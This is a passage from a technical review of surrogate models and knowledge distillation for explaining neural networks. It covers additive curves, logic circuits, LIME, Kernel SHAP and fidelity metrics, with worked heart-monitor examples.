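For data in tables, where each column already means something, an additive model is easier to read. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

g(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Each h can be plotted as a curve. In a model of pneumonia risk, a doctor would find the patient's breathing rate on one curve and age on another, then add the curves' heights at those points to the heights for the remaining features. Each height is the attribution for its feature. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted such models to neural networks by minimising the squared difference between the model's output and the network's logits or, for numerical predictions, the network's outputs.

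To check that the curves describe the network and not just the data, they also trained a network on pneumonia records in which broad medical ranges replaced the exact values of features such as breathing rate. The additive student was given the exact values and the network's outputs, but not the ranges. The student's curves still had steps at the boundaries between ranges, which could only have come from the network.

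In another case, the curve for a credit-scoring network rose with the time since a customer last opened an account, although the network's output was supposed to fall. Tan and colleagues then varied this feature in the network's own inputs, and the output rose for 70% of customers. This confirms that the curve describes the average, but it does not identify the customers in the other 30%.

A single curve works badly when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. In bicycle rental data, demand peaks from 7 to 9 in the morning and from 5 to 7 in the evening on working days, but in the middle of the day at weekends. An additive student has only one curve for the time of day, so it has to blend the two patterns. The network's typical (root-mean-square) error on the true rental figures was 0.38, but the student's typical difference from the network was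 0.92. Adding terms for pairs of features reduced the student's error on the true figures from 0.98 to 0.60. However, each such term is a surface instead of a curve, and the 12 features form 66 pairs.

Sometimes an interaction does not show up in a curve at all. Tan and colleagues trained a network on an artificial formula that included the product x₁x₂, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. When x₁ is 1, the product adds x₂ to the result, and when x₁ is −1, it subtracts x₂. These effects cancel on average, so the student's curve for x₂ looked the same as it did without the product. The problem was visible only in the fidelity score. The student's typical difference from the network was 0.08 or less for the formula without interactions and 0.35 after the researchers added this product and two other interactions.

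### Circuits of logic gates

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, November 2026) presents a method for distilling neural networks into circuits of Boolean gates such as AND and OR. The first layer compares features with thresholds and outputs yes or no. Each gate in the following layers combines two of these signals, and the last layer counts how many active gates support each class. One of the paper's circuits, for liver disease, uses four of the twelve available features. It classified one patient as diseased by 8 votes to 7, and a reader can trace each vote back to conditions such as an enzyme level above 40.62.

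These circuits are hard to train because gradient descent reduces the loss by changing parameters in small steps, and there is no small step from AND to OR. During training, each gate is therefore a weighted mixture of several operators, and each wire is a weighted mixture of possible connections. Training alternates between adjusting the operators and thresholds while the wiring is fixed, and adjusting the wiring while the operators are fixed. At the end, the circuit keeps definite gates and wires. The training signal weakens as it passes back through these mixtures. Suh and Jha used the teacher's probabilities because these probabilities provide a richer signal than the labels alone.

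They tested four versions of the method on 20 sets of tabular data. Two versions used the distillation loss in both phases, one only in the first and one only in the second. The largest gain was on the Liver data set, where balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) rose from 59.4% to 74.9%, compared with 79.3% for the teacher. No version helped on the Stroke data. The main reported gains use the best of the four versions on each data set, which favours distillation. No single version beat the undistilled circuits on more than 11 of the 20 data sets, and the most successful one raised accuracy by an average of only about 0.9 percentage points.

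The distilled circuits needed between about 200 and 182,000 elementary logic operations per prediction, while every teacher needed more than 7 million. On three data sets, the best distilled circuit was also more accurate than its teacher. On Heart, for example, it reached 86.6% and the teacher 83.8%. On one of the three, the undistilled circuit did just as well as the distilled one.

Suh and Jha report accuracy and how much computation the circuits need, but not how often the circuits agree with their teachers. They don't need that figure for their purpose, since they discard the teacher and the circuit explains its own decisions exactly. But the results don't support treating a circuit as an explanation of the network that trained it. On the PDAC data, the best circuit reached 56.8% accuracy and its teacher 83.7%, so the two must disagree on at least 26.9% of cases, averaged over the classes.

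### More accurate than the teacher

A student that beats its teacher must disagree with it somewhere. On the Heart data, the class-averaged disagreement must be at least 2.8%. Like the more accurate surrogate in the table of heart recordings, the student cannot explain the teacher's mistakes that it corrects. Good accuracy after compression is therefore no evidence of a good explanation. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more broadly against treating a retained score as sufficient proof that distillation has worked.

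In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy and fidelity separately. They often gave the student the same design as the teacher, so that a perfect copy was possible. With a small network on MNIST, student and teacher agreed on more than 99% of test images. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, they agreed on fewer than 80%, even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images to the student's training data. Without the added images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. Adding them made the student imitate the teacher more closely and so lose part of that advantage.

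Agreement was somewhat higher when the teacher averaged the predictions of five networks, but it still reached at most 86%. Students trained on a different teacher often agreed with this one nearly as well. Much of the agreement evidently comes from competent models giving the same right answers, so a fidelity score is more informative when compared with an independent model's agreement with the same teacher.

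A lack of training examples could not fully explain the mismatch, because students also failed to match their teachers on the images used for distillation. In one test, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on 79% of those images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 37.5% or more, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Because the two networks had the same design, the student could have copied the teacher exactly, but gradient descent did not find the right weights from a random start. Soft trees and logic circuits also learn by gradient descent, and they have the further disadvantage that usually no setting of their parameters would copy the teacher exactly.

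Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, compared students' and teachers' probabilities case by case in more than 20 settings and found that students usually exaggerate the teacher's confidence. In image tasks, when the teacher gave its answer a low probability, the student tended to give that answer an even lower one. In most of the language tasks, students gave even higher probabilities to answers the teacher had rated as highly probable. A distilled student of the heart patch's network could therefore give a borderline alarm a lower probability than the network did.

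### What passes from teacher to student

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models to find out how much of a student's agreement with its teacher comes from distillation. They compared distilled students with networks trained without a teacher, and with students whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability. In one image task, distilled students disagreed with the teacher on 15.1% of images, and networks trained without it disagreed on 15.3%. Distillation had a larger effect on a small language model trained on Shakespeare, reducing disagreement from 24.6% to 18.2%. The uninformative teacher often produced the most accurate students, which suggests that part of the usual gain in accuracy comes just from softening the labels.

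Where distillation increased agreement, it did so mostly on the teacher's mistakes. In the Shakespeare task, agreement rose by up to 10 percentage points on predictions that the teacher got wrong and by just over 2 points on those it got right. Some of this difference may be because two reasonably good models already agree on most correct predictions, which leaves less room for improvement there. But students can also copy specific errors. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a teacher on text in which "tha" replaced "the". When tested on ordinary text, the teacher produced "tha" 454 times, a student that relied mainly on the teacher 436 times, and a network trained without a teacher 106 times. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tested networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions. Distilled students repeated more of their teacher's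 mistakes than undistilled ones in all 30 pairs tested.

Mason-Williams and colleagues regard the student's copying of the teacher's mistakes as a safety problem. It is one if the student makes the decisions, but a student used only to explain the teacher's decisions should reproduce the mistakes too.

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) argue that softer labels do not account for the gain in accuracy. When their students had only a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training data, distillation raised accuracy from 35.4% to about 61%, while softening the labels without a teacher added less than half a percentage point. With all the data, distillation added only 2.1 points. Fidelity rose more when accuracy rose more, though it never reached 100%. Mason-Williams and colleagues gave their students as much data as their teachers had, so the two studies conflict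 less than they seem to. The teacher's probabilities appear to matter most when examples are scarce, as they often are in medicine.

Fidelity and accuracy don't always go together. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher. A student can also match its teacher well but do badly at the task. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analysed a mathematical model in which the teacher cannot represent one of the factors behind the true answers. As that factor became more important, the student's error on the task rose, while its match with the teacher stayed the same. Such a student would be a poor replacement for a good detector, but it could still describe its flawed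 teacher faithfully.

Raising the temperature can improve one kind of fidelity while worsening another. When Mason-Williams and colleagues raised it from 1 to 2 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, students that relied mainly on the teacher came closer to its full set of probabilities. But their top answers differed from the teacher's on 26.4% of images, up from 23.5%, so they agreed with the teacher no better than a network trained without one. Stanton and colleagues, using different networks and CIFAR-100, had found better agreement on top answers at a temperature of 4 than at 1. An engineer therefore has to try several temperatures and compare the students on the top answer or the probabilities, depending on which the explanation will use.

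## Surrogates fitted around a single decision

The trees, curves and circuits described so far are global surrogates. A local surrogate can be simpler, because a weighted sum of a few features may closely match the teacher's outputs for inputs near one recording, even if no readable model can do so for all inputs.

### How LIME builds an explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME first divides the input into recognisable components, such as the words of a message or regions of similar pixels in a photograph. For the heart patch, these could be twelve quarter-second segments of the signal. It then varies the input by switching off random selections of components, for example by deleting words, greying out regions or flattening segments. It runs the teacher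 on each variation and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the original.

The linear model g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) · (h(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here h(z) is the teacher's output for variation z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which components are still present. The weight π(z) is exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance from z to the original input and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A variation at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ a weight of 0.02. Ω(g) is infinite if g uses more than K components and zero otherwise, which limits g to at most K components. Trying every set of K components would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It then refits the coefficients of the chosen K components to produce the explanation.

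In one timing example, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variations, so a single explanation required 5,000 runs of the teacher. At 80 milliseconds per run, this would take the patch's processor nearly seven minutes.

Such an explanation can expose a bad teacher model. One classifier distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, LIME showed that the classifier was relying on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

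### The width of the neighbourhood

Suppose the patch's teacher computes an alarm score from two features, heart rate and the irregularity of the beats. The score rises by 0.2 for every 10 beats per minute between 90 and 110, and heart rate has no effect outside that range. The score also rises by 0.15 for every step of irregularity. The recording to be explained has a heart rate of 100. An engineer queries the teacher at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 beats per minute, each combined with five levels of irregularity, from two steps below the recording's level to two steps above. The table gives the slopes of the weighted linear fit to these 25 outputs, counting 10 beats per minute as one step.

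| Width σ, in steps | Weight one step away | Weight two steps away | Slope for heart rate | Slope for irregularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | almost 0 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.183 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.135 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.123 | 0.150 |

As the width grows, the flat parts of the heart-rate curve get more weight and make the fitted line less steep. If K is 1, LIME gives heart rate as the reason for the alarm at a width of 1 and irregularity at a width of 2. Both answers are right at their own scale, but a clinician who sees only one won't know the other exists.

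No generally accepted rule exists for choosing the neighbourhood's width. *Green LIME* (2025) calls a reasonable choice difficult, if not impossible, when the shape of the teacher's function is unclear, as it usually is with a black box. The choice matters most for borderline cases. In a two-feature example in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), LIME's attributions were similar for narrow and wide neighbourhoods well inside a class, but differed significantly near the boundary between classes.

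LIME can mislead even when the teacher is itself linear. For tabular data, the standard version replaces each feature with a yes-or-no indicator of whether a sampled value falls in the same quarter of the training data as the original value. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the coefficients to which a slightly simplified form of this version converges. One example is the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features matter equally, with eight irrelevant features added. At a width of 1, the coefficients for x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient for x₂ converged to zero, so the explanation omitted an important feature and more samples would not restore it.

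A very narrow neighbourhood has a different drawback. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, found that narrowing it raised the linear model's R² against the teacher but made repeated runs agree less, because points that lie close together give a poor estimate of the slope. Their program lets the user set a target R², such as 0.9, and searches for the widest neighbourhood that reaches it. In a one-feature example, the search tried 60 widths, each with a new run of LIME. At 5,000 samples per run, it would need 300,000 teacher queries for a single explanation.

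### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced LIME's distance-based weights with weights derived from the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. In a model, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added to those before it, taken over every possible order of the features.

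In one of their examples, a sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, the fever adds 5 if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. The cough's value is also 1, and the two values sum to the patient's score of 2.

Kernel SHAP computes these values with a linear regression on the same kind of on-and-off variations that LIME uses. The weight of a variation depends only on how many of the M components are still present. If that number is k, the weight is

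π(z′) = (M − 1) / (C(M, k) · k · (M − k))

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k components out of M. With ten components, a variation that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, and a variation that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. The formula contains no width to tune. When k is 0 or M the weight is infinite, which forces the linear model to match the teacher exactly on the original input and on the input with everything switched off.

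Shapley values add three guarantees. The attributions sum to the difference between the teacher's output and its output when all features are missing. A missing feature gets an attribution of zero. If the teacher changes so that a feature contributes more, regardless of which other features are present, that feature's attribution cannot fall. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other way of splitting an output into a sum of feature effects has all three properties. LIME's weights can violate the first and the third.

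None of this ensures that the linear model imitates the teacher well. In the sickness example, it predicts a score of 1 for a patient with only a fever, but the real score is 5. A doctor who sees an attribution of 1 might conclude that curing the fever would lower this patient's score by 1, when it would raise the score by 3.

An exact calculation needs the teacher's output for all 2^M combinations, which is 4,096 for twelve components and more than a million for twenty. An engineer could query every combination of the patch's twelve segments in about five and a half minutes on the ordinary processor. For longer inputs, Kernel SHAP uses a random sample of combinations. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) tested Kernel SHAP on three tables with 12 to 96 features. Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 combinations to match the accuracy of the paper's own faster method, or 250 to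 1,000 if each combination was paired with its opposite. Each combination can take many teacher runs, because a common way to remove a feature is to average the teacher's output over replacement values from many other records. With 100 such records, 1,000 combinations take 100,000 runs. Faster methods exist for particular kinds of teacher, such as tree ensembles.

### Inputs that could not occur

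Most teachers cannot run with part of the input missing, so both LIME and Kernel SHAP have to substitute other values. If LIME flattens a segment of the heart signal that contains a beat, the result looks like a missed beat, which the teacher may well label abnormal. The alarm score could then rise for a reason unrelated to the patient.

Tabular data has the same problem, as it did with TREPAN. According to *Regional Explanations* (2026), LIME's usual sampling ignores the dependencies between features, and Kernel SHAP often relies on the same simplification. Either method could query the teacher with a patient whose heart rate is 150 beats per minute but whose beats are one second apart, which is arithmetically impossible.

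One remedy is to fill each gap with values that are plausible given the remaining features. Jethani and colleagues trained an extra network to estimate the teacher's average output over such values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables.

However, this remedy changes what an attribution means. Suppose the teacher uses heart rate and ignores the spacing of the beats. Since heart rate can be calculated from the spacing alone, each feature gets half the credit. The clinician then learns which features carry the information behind the alarm, but could wrongly conclude that the teacher uses both. This makes the surrogate less faithful if it is supposed to explain how the teacher itself works, even though every query was realistic.

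### Different answers from repeated runs

LIME draws its variations at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) used LIME to explain one prediction of a breast-cancer model 100 times, with 1,000 samples per run and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared consistently across the runs.

The results were worse for a neural network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 25 measurements at each of 24 time points. Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of five-feature explanations by dividing the number of features the two lists shared by the number that appeared in either list. Two lists that share two features score 2/8, or 0.25. For two patients, 20 runs of LIME gave average scores of 0.26 and 0.18, so most of the features changed from one run to the next.

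Their method, S-LIME, tests whether the leading candidate feature would probably still beat the runner-up if LIME drew new samples. If not, it draws more. With a limit of 100,000 samples, the two scores rose to 1.00 and 0.78. This fits *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), which shows mathematically that the explanation settles on a fixed value as the number of samples grows. On the patch's ordinary processor, though, 100,000 queries would take more than two hours. An engineer could also fix the random seed so that every run uses the same samples. The explanation would then never change, but it would still depend on one arbitrary draw.

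### Curved and tree-shaped surrogates

In the two-feature example, a straight line fits badly because the heart-rate curve bends at 90 and 110. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduces HF-LIME, a local surrogate that can bend. It consists of hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a chosen point and rise in a straight line on the other. Two hinges reproduce the heart-rate curve exactly. One adds 0.02 for every beat per minute above 90, and the other subtracts 0.02 for every beat above 110. HF-LIME also draws its samples from the neighbourhood, whereas LIME samples much more widely and gives distant points little weight.

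Tests of HF-LIME covered five tables (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver disease), three kinds of teacher and six widths. Its error, the typical difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the teacher's, was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. Much of the gain came from better sampling. LEMON, an earlier method that samples the same way but fits a straight line, already had an error 47% below LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% below LEMON's. For neural-network teachers at LIME's default width, HF-LIME's error was still between 0.14 and 0.31, enough to make a confident alarm look borderline.

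Shrestha and colleagues consider hinge models about as readable as linear ones, but they did not test this with readers. In the example, a clinician would have to follow two bends and two slopes instead of LIME's single number. HF-LIME can combine the coefficients of a feature's hinges into one score, but this loses the locations of the bends. If the score is a simple sum, +0.02 and −0.02 cancel, and heart rate appears to have no effect.

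*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) replaces LIME's linear model with a tree. The method fits an ordinary decision tree to the teacher's outputs in the neighbourhood, converts it into a small neural network with soft splits, and refines it by gradient descent. The teacher in the main tests was a neural network with four hidden layers. The table shows each surrogate's R² against the teacher on nearby samples. GLIME is an earlier variant of LIME that keeps the linear model but samples closer to the input.

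| Data set | LIME, linear | GLIME, linear | LIME, ordinary tree | LIME, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.825 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.640 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.420 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.510 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.590 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.465 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
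| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on six of the eight data sets. On Ames Housing, linear LIME did better, so added flexibility doesn't always make a surrogate more faithful. On Wine and Digits, the best surrogate still did not account for more than 40% of the variation in the teacher's outputs.

Flexibility also made the explanations less repeatable. On Digits, the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs fell from 0.98 for the linear model to 0.82 for the neural tree, where 1 means identical proportions. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation could help uncover a more faithful explanation. But a clinician who receives two different explanations of one alarm can't tell which is more faithful without measuring each against the teacher. The neural tree is also harder to read than an ordinary one. Its designers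 point out that a reader can still trace a path from root to leaf, but that path is only part of the explanation, as it is in Frosst and Hinton's soft trees when they average their leaves.

### Explainers trained once

All of these methods start from scratch for every input. That is too slow for systems that must respond within milliseconds, such as the financial risk models that *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes. FastSHAP, by Jethani and colleagues, instead trains a second neural network, the explainer, to produce Shapley values for any input in a single pass.

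FastSHAP trains an explainer without first computing Shapley values for thousands of inputs to use as correct answers, which would take a lot of computation. Instead, it uses Kernel SHAP's regression error as the training loss. Each training step draws an input, a class and a random combination of features, and the explainer outputs an attribution for every feature. The loss is the squared difference between the summed attributions of the features in the combination and the change in the teacher's output when those features are present. If the explainer is flexible enough and has enough data, only the exact Shapley values minimize this loss.

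A final correction makes the attributions sum to the change in the teacher's output. Suppose the explainer assigns 0.30, 0.10 and 0 to three features, but the output changed by 0.55. The correction divides the missing 0.15 equally among them, giving 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. Jethani and colleagues proved that this step brings the attributions as a whole closer to the true Shapley values, but it can give an irrelevant feature a small share of the credit, as it might for the third feature here.

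Most of the computation now happens before the first explanation. On a set of small photographs, training took about as long as explaining 1,500 images with Kernel SHAP, and each explanation after that took almost no time. As with a global tree, the training can run on a large computer, so it is worthwhile for a device that will raise thousands of alarms.

The explainer also makes its own errors. Running more queries can reduce Kernel SHAP's error on an important case, but a trained explainer returns the same answer every time. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how well a single-pass explainer for text reproduced Shapley values estimated by sampling. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, was 0.61 on Yelp reviews and 0.42 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. At 0.42, the explainer often ranks words differently from the sampling method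 it is supposed to replace.

Some of the error can come from the extra network that estimates the teacher's output when features are missing. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces that network with single random samples. In a small version of the game Mastermind, this halved total training time and kept the network's errors out of the explainer.

*Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) points out that the explainer is usually a black box itself. A clinician can read its attributions but can't see how it computed them, so the only way to check them is to query the teacher again. In the image tests of Jethani and colleagues, the explainer had nearly the same design as the teacher. On the heart patch, a second network of that size would also roughly double the memory needed for weights.

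ViaSHAP trains one model to produce both the prediction and its attributions, so it doesn't need a second network. An engineer who already has a trained teacher would have to replace it with the new model. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) extends ViaSHAP to networks pretrained on many tables.

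## How fidelity is measured and what the number leaves out

The tree that Trustee extracted from the VPN classifier had a fidelity of 1.00, the neural trees fitted to California house prices reached 0.96, and the I-Net's trees averaged 86.2%. These figures are not comparable because the first is an F1 score, the second an R² and the third a share of matching labels, and each comes from a different set of inputs. *Unifying VXAI*, which sorts the evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, lists 34 publications that compare a surrogate's outputs with its teacher's. It notes that few metrics of any kind come with a threshold for a good score.

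### Labels, numbers and probabilities

In the table, h is the teacher and g the surrogate. In the divergence, p and q are the class probabilities the teacher and surrogate give to the same input.

| Measure | Formula | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | share of inputs with g(x) = h(x) | Classes are all common, and every mismatch matters equally |
| Agreement on class c | among inputs with h(x) = c, the share with g(x) = c | A class is rare or especially important |
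| Root-mean-square difference | √(mean of (g(x) − h(x))²) | Outputs are numbers in units that readers know |
| R² | 1 − mean of (g(x) − h(x))² ÷ variance of h(x) | Outputs are numbers on different scales |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | mean of Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i) | Readers need the teacher's confidence as well as its answer |
| Local fidelity | any of the above, on inputs near x₀ | The surrogate explains only the decision on x₀ |

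Label agreement is a poor measure of fidelity for a device that rarely raises an alarm. Suppose the heart patch's network labels 40 of 1,000 recordings abnormal, and a surrogate labels 20 of those 40 abnormal and everything else normal. The surrogate agrees with the network on 980 recordings, or 98%, but on only half of the alarms. A model that labeled every recording normal would score 96%. If clinicians ask for an explanation only when the patch raises an alarm, half of their explanations will come from a surrogate that labeled the recording normal.

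Another surrogate could also reach 98% by matching all 40 alarms and adding 20 of its own. It would be much more useful beside the network, because users would only ask it to explain alarms that the network raised. Agreement on the network's alarms is 50% for the first surrogate and 100% for the second. The F1 score, which also counts the surrogate's extra alarms, is 0.67 for the first and 0.80 for the second. An overall figure can also hide lower agreement for one group of patients, such as women or older people.

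A similar calculation works for a single rule. If a rule labels 30 recordings abnormal and the network agrees on 27 of them, the rule's fidelity is 90%. A clinician given that rule as an explanation needs this figure more than the average for the whole list.

For numerical outputs, R² depends on how much the teacher's outputs vary as well as on how closely the surrogate follows them. Suppose the root-mean-square difference between a surrogate's risk scores and the teacher's is 4 points. If the teacher's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across the test patients, R² is 1 − 16/100, or 0.84. On a ward where the patients are more alike and the standard deviation is only 5 points, the same difference gives an R² of 1 − 16/25, or 0.36. A doctor who knows what 4 points of risk mean can judge from the root-mean-square difference whether the surrogate is close enough.

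Comparing probabilities shows mismatches that comparing labels misses. If the teacher gives "abnormal" a probability of 0.51 and the surrogate gives it 0.49, their labels differ, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the teacher gives it 0.99 and the surrogate 0.51, the labels match and the divergence is 0.62. However, a tree grown on labels often has leaves that give some class a probability of exactly zero. The divergence is infinite for any input in such a leaf if the teacher gives that class a nonzero probability. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) compares probabilities by their absolute differences, which are always finite.

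Researchers have to measure a local surrogate's fidelity on inputs near the one being explained. Matching the teacher on that input alone proves almost nothing, since Kernel SHAP's linear model does so by construction, and a model that gave the same output for every input could do so too. The test inputs can be real neighbours from the data or artificial variations. A narrower neighbourhood usually raises R², as it did in the OptiLIME experiments, so a local fidelity figure means little unless the neighbourhood's width is reported with it. A heatmap has no outputs to compare with the teacher's, so researchers test it in other ways, such as deleting the parts of the input that it highlights.

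### Which inputs the figure covers

The tree that Marton and colleagues extracted from a credit-card network matched it on 82.7% of invented clients and 25.3% of real ones, so a fidelity figure can mislead badly without a description of the inputs used to measure it. Real inputs can also differ from one another. In Eshbaugh's housing experiment, the network and its linear surrogate both learned from areas in the middle 80% of the income range. The table compares them in those areas and in the areas at either end of the range. Errors are root-mean-square, measured against the true prices.

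| Areas | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Poorest tenth | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Richest tenth | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Someone who tested the surrogate only on middle-income areas would overestimate how well it explains the network's prices in poor ones. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network's highly nonlinear behaviour in poor areas. Part of it could also come from the formula, since the network's prices may vary less among poor areas, and less variation lowers R² for errors of the same size. The root-mean-square difference between surrogate and network would help separate the two causes. The surrogate's disadvantage in predicting true prices was smaller in the poorest tenth (0.128) than in the middle (0.199), although its fidelity was less than half as high.

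For a controller, the choice of test inputs is harder still. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, notes that an engineer could test the surrogate on situations that the teacher gets into, situations that the surrogate gets into, or a selection of critical moments. Each choice gives a different fidelity. Bewley cites an experiment with decision trees that imitated car-driving programs. The largest trees matched the programs on at least 99.9% of unseen cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. If a car makes ten decisions a second, 99.9% agreement still allows about six mismatches in ten minutes. The average counts a mismatch that steers the car into a wall the same as one on an empty road.

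### How many inputs a test needs

Suppose a surrogate agrees with its teacher on 95 of 100 test recordings. Another 100 recordings would probably give a slightly different count. If p is the observed agreement and n the number of independent inputs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is 2.2 percentage points here. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 90.7% to 99.3%. That formula is unreliable when p is close to 100%, and a standard correction, the Wilson interval, gives 88.8% to 97.8%. The test therefore can't distinguish a surrogate that is wrong about one output in nine from one that is wrong about one in 45. With 950 agreements in 1,000, the interval narrows to between 93.5% and 96.2%.

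For a rare class, the precision of the agreement estimate depends on the number of test inputs in that class. In the alarm example, the surrogate matched 20 of the network's 40 alarms, so its agreement on alarms could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 65%, even though the test used 1,000 recordings.

When a test finds no disagreements at all, the standard error formula gives zero, which is clearly wrong. A better approach is to ask how high the true disagreement rate d could be without making a perfect result unlikely. The probability of n agreements in a row is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for d gives

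d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 agreements in 100 trials, the true disagreement rate could still be about 3%, and after 1,000 in 1,000 it could be 0.3%. The heart patch produces 86,400 labels a day, so 0.3% would mean about 260 mismatches.

These calculations assume that the inputs are independent and come from the same source as those the surrogate will later receive. Consecutive windows on the patch share two of their three seconds, so 1,000 windows from one patient contain much less information than 1,000 windows from different patients. The bound also doesn't cover deliberately altered inputs. Trustee's tree matched the VPN classifier on every test recording, but its predictions failed once the researchers rewrote three bytes. However, a fidelity test needs no diagnoses, because the teacher supplies the answers, so an engineer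 can use all of a large archive of unlabelled heart recordings.

Choosing the best of many surrogates by their test scores makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose an engineer trains 50 surrogates that all have a true fidelity of 95% and tests each on a fresh sample of 100 inputs. There is about an 85% chance that at least one will score 99% or 100%. *Unifying VXAI* relates this kind of problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. Testing the chosen surrogate on inputs not used for training or selection avoids the bias.

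### The fidelity–accuracy dilemma

Even a precise fidelity score on the right inputs does not measure accuracy. Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate, for example, had a fidelity of 0.92 but an R² of only 0.67 against the true costs.

The surprise comes partly from the scale of R². A fidelity of 0.92 leaves 8% of the variance in the network's outputs unexplained, but the typical difference between surrogate and network is the square root of 0.08, or 28% of the outputs' standard deviation. Likewise, the network's R² of 0.87 against the true costs means that its typical error was 36% of their standard deviation. If the outputs and the true costs vary about equally, these two errors can add up to 64% or partly cancel to 8%, so the surrogate's R² against the true costs could be anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.99. For class labels, by contrast, 92% agreement would keep the two models' accuracies within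 eight percentage points of each other.

Eshbaugh also tested noisy artificial data that follow the curve x·sin(x) between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetrical about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. The network fitted the data with an R² of 0.98, while its linear surrogate had a fidelity of −0.01. Here the fidelity score correctly showed that a straight line could not explain the network.

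Defenders of surrogates can reply that fidelity was never meant to measure accuracy. Eshbaugh accepts that fidelity is informative about the network's behaviour, but objects to treating a faithful surrogate as a guide to what drives insurance costs.

Many people treat explanations of a model as evidence about the data. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business studies that used LIME or SHAP (the family that includes Kernel SHAP) and found that about 42.5% did this. One study used attributions to infer which smartphone features customers prefer. Wang and colleagues then simulated data with known relationships and checked whether the attributions had the right direction and order of importance. They were often right on average but sometimes far off, even for models that predicted well. Among the properties of the data,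 correlation between features was the main cause of these errors.

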